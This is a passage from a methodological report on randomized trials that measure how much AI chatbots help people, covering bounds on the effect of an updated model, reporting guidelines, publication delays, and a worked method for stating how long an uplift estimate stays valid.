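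If the alarms perform equally well overall, survival with the updated alarm is at least 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 82.5%. Replacing the final zero with 100 gives a maximum of 92.5%. If the updated alarm performs better, doctors may respond to it more, so 80% becomes the minimum for the second group and the overall maximum rises to 96.5%. Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can narrow such bounds without further assumptions.

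They recommend including several models in a trial, which makes it more likely that one of them gave the same output as a future model. Including several models also allows a partial check of the assumptions. If patients do worse with the better-performing tool in cases where both tools gave the same output, the second assumption is false. In one of their simulations, the most accurate new model did not save the most lives, because many of its alerts were for patients doctors were already watching.

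In a follow-up from the same research group, *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) consider the second assumption likely to fail outside a narrow range of settings, because people who trust a tool more also follow its mistakes more. They assume instead that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that trust makes correct predictions more helpful and incorrect ones more harmful. In two simulations based on bail decisions, with outcomes between 0 and 1, these assumptions reduced the width of the bounds from 0.70 to 0.33 and from 0.36 to 0.12. Their method generally requires knowing the correct prediction for every person in the trial.

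Open-ended chat with experts doesn't fit either method well. A sepsis alarm uses a record that already exists, so researchers can run a new alarm on it. A scientist's second question depends on the chatbot's first answer, so nobody knows what she would have asked version B. Two versions also almost never write the same long answer, which puts nearly every participant in the group with no usable comparison. Version B's success rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With 40% of controls succeeding, its uplift could be anywhere from −40 to 60 percentage points, a range the team already knew before the trial.

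Researchers could sort answers into a few categories, such as correct, incorrect and refused, but the assumptions would still be doubtful. Two correct answers can differ greatly in how clearly they explain a step. A refusal takes time and may prompt the scientist to reword her question or give up. An expert who has come to trust a better model may also stop checking its work and miss an error she would have caught before.

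The bounds are more promising for narrow tools, such as a program that marks DNA sequences as correct or faulty before a laboratory orders them. A team could save every sequence from its trial and run the updated program on all of them, provided the scientists submitted each sequence before seeing any of the program's output. Even then, the result would describe how the update would have affected those scientists during the original trial, when they had less experience with AI and the control arm had weaker search tools.

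## Stating the period for which an uplift estimate holds

A team can state which model versions, people and dates its estimate covers, and how long readers should rely on it, even if it can't predict what a later model would have done in its trial. Existing reporting guidelines cover versions and dates fairly well, but hardly address how long a result holds.

### What the guidelines require

Two guidelines from 2020 cover medical trials of AI tools. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report they publish afterwards. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to the general standard for protocols. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, these include a plan for handling model updates.

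*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) describes CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist. One item requires researchers to state which version of the AI they used, whether earlier studies tested the same version, and whether it changed during the trial. If it did, they must describe the changes and the reasons for them. The general checklist already requires the dates of recruitment and follow-up, so a reader of a fully compliant report could work out roughly how many participants had each version.

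A team using a hosted chatbot may be unable to comply, because often only the provider knows what changed and why. Tools that keep learning from new data were discussed for CONSORT-AI but left out because there were no known tangible examples in healthcare. CONSORT-AI also adds nothing to CONSORT's general item on how widely a result applies, so it has no rule about how long a result holds.

Many AI trials do not even state which version they tested. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 medical AI trials published after the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. The median trial met 90% of the full checklist, but only 20% of trials met the item on stating the AI version. Of the 52 journals that published the trials, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it.

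CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is a newer guideline for studies of health advice from chatbots. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, it covers the model's identifier, how researchers developed and submitted their prompts, and how they archived the answers. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* also recorded access routes and testing dates to follow CHART. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* limits its findings to the five days of answer collection. Such a short window was easier to arrange than in an uplift trial, because the researchers graded chatbot answers directly and didn't have to wait for participants to complete tasks.

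Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, in *Frontier Lag*. It is mainly for studies that test a model on a practical task without a randomized trial. They audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of testing, and about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, explicitly excludes randomized trials.

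*Principles and Guidelines* is the closest fit, because it covers uplift trials specifically. None of its 33 guidelines is devoted to model versions, but several passages bear on them:

- Guideline 6 tells researchers to consider whether their findings depend on the period or the particular AI system, and to state when readers should not extrapolate from them.
- Guideline 29 includes changes to the AI system during the study in a long list of sensitivity checks, along with learning effects and the timing of effects.
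- Guideline 32 recommends a live dashboard with preset rules for pausing or stopping a study. The dashboard tracks enrolment, dropout and data quality, but not the model's behaviour.
- The appendices list version drift as a threat to internal validity and suggest careful wording for other versions, such as that generalization to them "is uncertain and requires replication or transport analyses". (Transport analyses are statistical methods for applying a result in a new setting.)

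A team could follow all of this advice and still publish a result with no end date.

### How old the evidence is when it appears

The results of Active Site's laboratory trial came out in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended on 22 August 2025 and about seven months after its midpoint. By then, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.1. The computer-based study by Scale AI and SecureBio probably finished collecting data in late June 2025 and appeared in 2026, at least six months later.

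A developer can test a model before releasing it, so it can publish sooner than an independent team, which usually has to wait for the release. Anthropic published its expert trial of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the month the model came out.

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) measured the age of models in 1,845 publications that compared language models with each other or with a standard. In the median publication, the newest model was 474 days old, or almost 16 months. Of the publications from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

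Faster peer review would remove only part of this delay. Among 545 journal articles with usable dates, the model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of 137 more days. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, had a median model age of 218 days. Different kinds of research may account for some of the gap between preprints and newly submitted manuscripts.

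*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records. The median randomized trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. Half of the 58 trials that named a model gave no version, access date or similar identifier.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag mainly to researchers' choice of model rather than to the time rigorous research takes. They found that 62% of randomized trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that were still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other designs.

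That conclusion is weaker than it looks, partly because the second comparison included only 22 trials. A slow trial is also more likely to count as a study of a discontinued family, because the developer has more time to discontinue the family before the paper appears. The main analysis also seems to date an active family from its latest release, since a separate check assumes the earliest one. If so, a two-year trial of an early Claude model could look almost up to date. The advice to use the newest model available when registering a protocol is still sensible, since it takes little effort to follow.

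A result can still hold after the model it tested has been replaced. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, distinguishes a model's age from "claim currency", the extent to which evidence still supports a conclusion after the technology changes. He expects rankings and statements about what AI can or can't do to go out of date fastest, and findings about trust, learning or working habits to last longer. An uplift estimate belongs partly to each group, because it depends on both the model's ability and how people use its answers. Few researchers check whether their conclusions still hold. In Iacono's sample of 40 publications, which he chose for variety and not at random, only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model.

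### Calculating a validity window

A validity window is the period, and the conditions, for which a study's estimate can still support a stated decision. A team could calculate it in four steps:

1. Name the decision and the uplift at which it would change.
2. Find the margin, which is the distance from that threshold to the nearer end of the confidence interval.
3. Divide the margin by the fastest plausible monthly change towards the threshold.
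4. List the events that would end the window early.

Suppose a university will buy chatbot subscriptions for its scientists if the subscriptions raise the success rate by at least 5 percentage points. It consults a trial like the earlier made-up one, but with 1,200 scientists instead of 120. The estimated uplift is still 15 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 21. The margin is the distance from the threshold to the lower end of the interval, 9 − 5 = 4 points, rather than the 10 points between the threshold and the estimate.

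The team judges from its record of AI features in the control arm's software that uplift could fall by up to half a point a month as controls get more help. The window is then 4 / 0.5 = 8 months. It should start at the middle of data collection, because the estimate is an average over the whole trial. If the trial ran from January to June, the window would run from the end of March to the end of November. A report published at the end of July would be useful for four months, but one published at the end of December would be a month too late.

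With only 120 scientists, the interval's lower bound was about −3 points, already below the threshold. The trial would have no validity window for this decision, however quickly the team published. Imprecision is a bigger problem for many small studies of experts than the age of their results.

The monthly change is the hardest number to find. As a rough illustration, the effect on returning developers in METR's developer trials changed by 37 points in about seven months. The next table shows what different readings of those trials imply for a study with a ten-point margin.

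| Reading of the METR results | Change over seven months | Change per month | Time to use up a ten-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers, low end of interval | 7 points | 1.0 | 10 months |
| New developers | 23 points | 3.3 | 3 months |
| Returning developers | 37 points | 5.3 | 2 months |
| Returning developers, high end of interval | 67 points | 9.6 | 1 month |

The central estimate of two months is fragile even for software, because it comes from drawing a straight line between two measurements, and models improve in steps. If a single release had caused the whole 37-point change, a ten-point margin would have lasted until the day of that release and then disappeared. At Anthropic's recent pace, two months would include two or three releases, any of which might change uplift a lot or not at all.

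The rate is also confounded, because the people, tools and tasks changed along with the models between METR's two trials. Uplift could change at a different rate next year even if models kept improving at the same pace. A rate measured in software may be of very little use to a biologist, and rates can also differ between tasks within biology. Iacono describes the "half-lives" in his title as a metaphor and does not estimate a general rate of decay.

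A team without repeated trials in its own field can still do the calculation in reverse, by choosing a period and working out how slowly uplift would have to fall for the estimate to hold that long. In the university's case, a four-point margin lasts a year only if uplift falls by less than a third of a point a month. Readers can judge whether that rate is plausible, which makes it more useful than an expiry date given without a reason.

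### Why a finding of no uplift expires sooner

A change in uplift shortens the period for which an estimate holds only if it is towards the threshold. Findings of little or no uplift therefore hold for an especially short time when a better model could increase the effect.

A trial may find that a model gives novices little help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, but that finding may no longer apply once a better model is available. It can also stop applying while the model stays the same, because people learn to use the model and other companies build tools around it. According to Luca Righetti's account for METR, 40% of participants in Active Site's trial never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the chatbots diagnose failed experiments. People who had learned to upload photographs might have got more help from the same models.

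One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues similarly points out that a trial measures how well people use AI now, but a safety decision often depends on how well they will use the released model over the next few years. A null result from a short trial applies to current use and may be a poor guide to later use.

Some null results did not support a reassuring conclusion even when their trials ended. Active Site's result, for example, was consistent with a doubling of the chance of success.

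A finding of substantial uplift usually holds for longer than a finding of little or no uplift. If novices can complete the procedure with a particular model, others can probably do so for as long as they have access to it, and later models will usually help at least as much. The result can then serve as a lower bound on later uplift. This bound should be taken from the low end of the confidence interval, because first estimates are often too high. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

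The lower bound can still fail in three ways:

- The provider tightens its safeguards. If the trial used a version without safeguards, its estimate of what that version can do remains valid, but members of the public get less help.
- Access ends because the provider retires the model and its successors refuse the same requests. This can't happen with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
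- The control arm catches up. Uplift then shrinks even if people with the model perform exactly as well as before.

A smaller difference for the last reason doesn't mean that the danger has fallen, because more people can now do the task. An expert quoted by Paskov and colleagues calls this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the comparison keeps shifting, so large changes in what people can do may go unnoticed. A misuse study should therefore report each arm's success rate as well as the difference.

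The same asymmetry affects decisions about benefits. A finding that AI doesn't help, like METR's early finding of a slowdown, may reverse as models improve. A finding that it does help is less likely to reverse, although a stricter filter or better tools for the control group could reduce the benefit.

### Expiry by date and by event

A fixed end date is easy to understand and doesn't require anyone to notice a change. It also allows for gradual trends that have no release date, such as users gaining skill. But with a year-long period, an estimate could still be treated as current months after a much better model arrives.

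Event-based expiry responds faster. Iacono suggests reviewing a claim after a major successor in the same model family, the retirement of the tested model, or a material change in its tools or routing. A team needs to define "major" and "material" in advance, or it can dismiss every inconvenient release as minor. But if every new Claude model had closed the window in the second half of 2026, the average window would not have lasted much more than three weeks. Anthropic's rule is looser and may exempt models that don't advance the frontier.

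A quick test can help a team decide whether a new release matters. Iacono recommends choosing a small set of cases in advance, including difficult and borderline ones, and running the new model on them. In an uplift study, the new model could attempt the participants' tasks alone, and the original graders could score its results alongside saved attempts by the model the study tested. If the new model did clearly better, the team would suspend the stated period until it had tested some people with that model. This test would miss cases where the new model performs similarly alone but people use it more effectively. Iacono also notes that nobody has yet established whether small reruns predict the results of full ones.

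Date and event rules work best together, with the period ending at whichever comes first. Iacono uses both for his own paper, which he will review when he expands the sample, when important new evidence appears, or on 17 July 2027.

Once the stated period ends, someone has to collect new data. In his METR post, Righetti proposes running an in-depth trial of several models about every six months, and perhaps more often later. These trials would help validate the cheaper benchmarks that companies run on every model between trials. They would also gradually add to the data pairing benchmark scores with human results, which are now scarce.

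Even regular trials would leave decision-makers with fairly old evidence. Suppose each trial lasts two months and takes six more to publish, as Active Site's did. At publication, the results would describe conditions seven months earlier, measured from the middle of the trial. Six months later, just before the next report came out, they would be 13 months old. Publishing within one month would cut those ages to two and eight months, without requiring more participants.

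Righetti limits his proposal to releases that developers can substantially reverse. A company can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model if a later trial finds more uplift than expected, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models, to risks too serious to tolerate between trials, or to cases where the next trial is too far away. Regular trials would also need permanent staff. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, although Righetti expects later ones to be quicker.

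For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, he suggests a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting people and measures their performance as new models come out. If recruitment to the control arm continued too, every model would have controls from the same dates, and there would be no gap in the evidence while a team set up the next study.

A continuous trial needs many participants to estimate each model's uplift precisely. If ten people joined each arm every month and a new model arrived every three months, each model would have 30 AI users and 30 controls. With success rates of 65% and 40%, the 95% confidence interval around the 25-point uplift would be about ±24 points. A trial of that size could detect a dramatic jump but would miss most ordinary improvements. With 100 people joining each arm every month, the interval would narrow to about ±8 points, but few fields have that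 many experts available.

### A reporting statement

Iacono offers a template that records when the researchers tested a system, its exact configuration, what has changed since, whether they repeated any tests, and when they will next review the claim. He wrote it for generative-AI research in general, so it has no place for a control arm or for the threshold at which a decision would change. A statement for the university's trial, assuming it ran in 2026 and the provider switched versions at the start of May, could read:

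1. The trial enrolled 1,200 scientists evenly between 1 January and 30 June 2026, and each attempted one task in the month of enrolment.
2. AI users had version A until 30 April and version B from 1 May, both through the team's own interface. The version log gives the full configuration.
3. Controls had the internet and their usual office software. A separate log lists the AI features these tools contained each month.
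4. In the AI arm 55% succeeded, compared with 40% of controls, a difference of 15 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 21). This is the effect of access over those six months, not the effect of either version alone.
5. Until 30 November 2026, the result supports buying subscriptions for similar scientists and tasks if an uplift of 5 points would justify the cost. It does not support decisions about misuse.
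6. The window closes early if the provider withdraws version B, if refusals of the daily test prompts rise by 5 percentage points for a week, or if a full AI assistant becomes standard in the controls' software.
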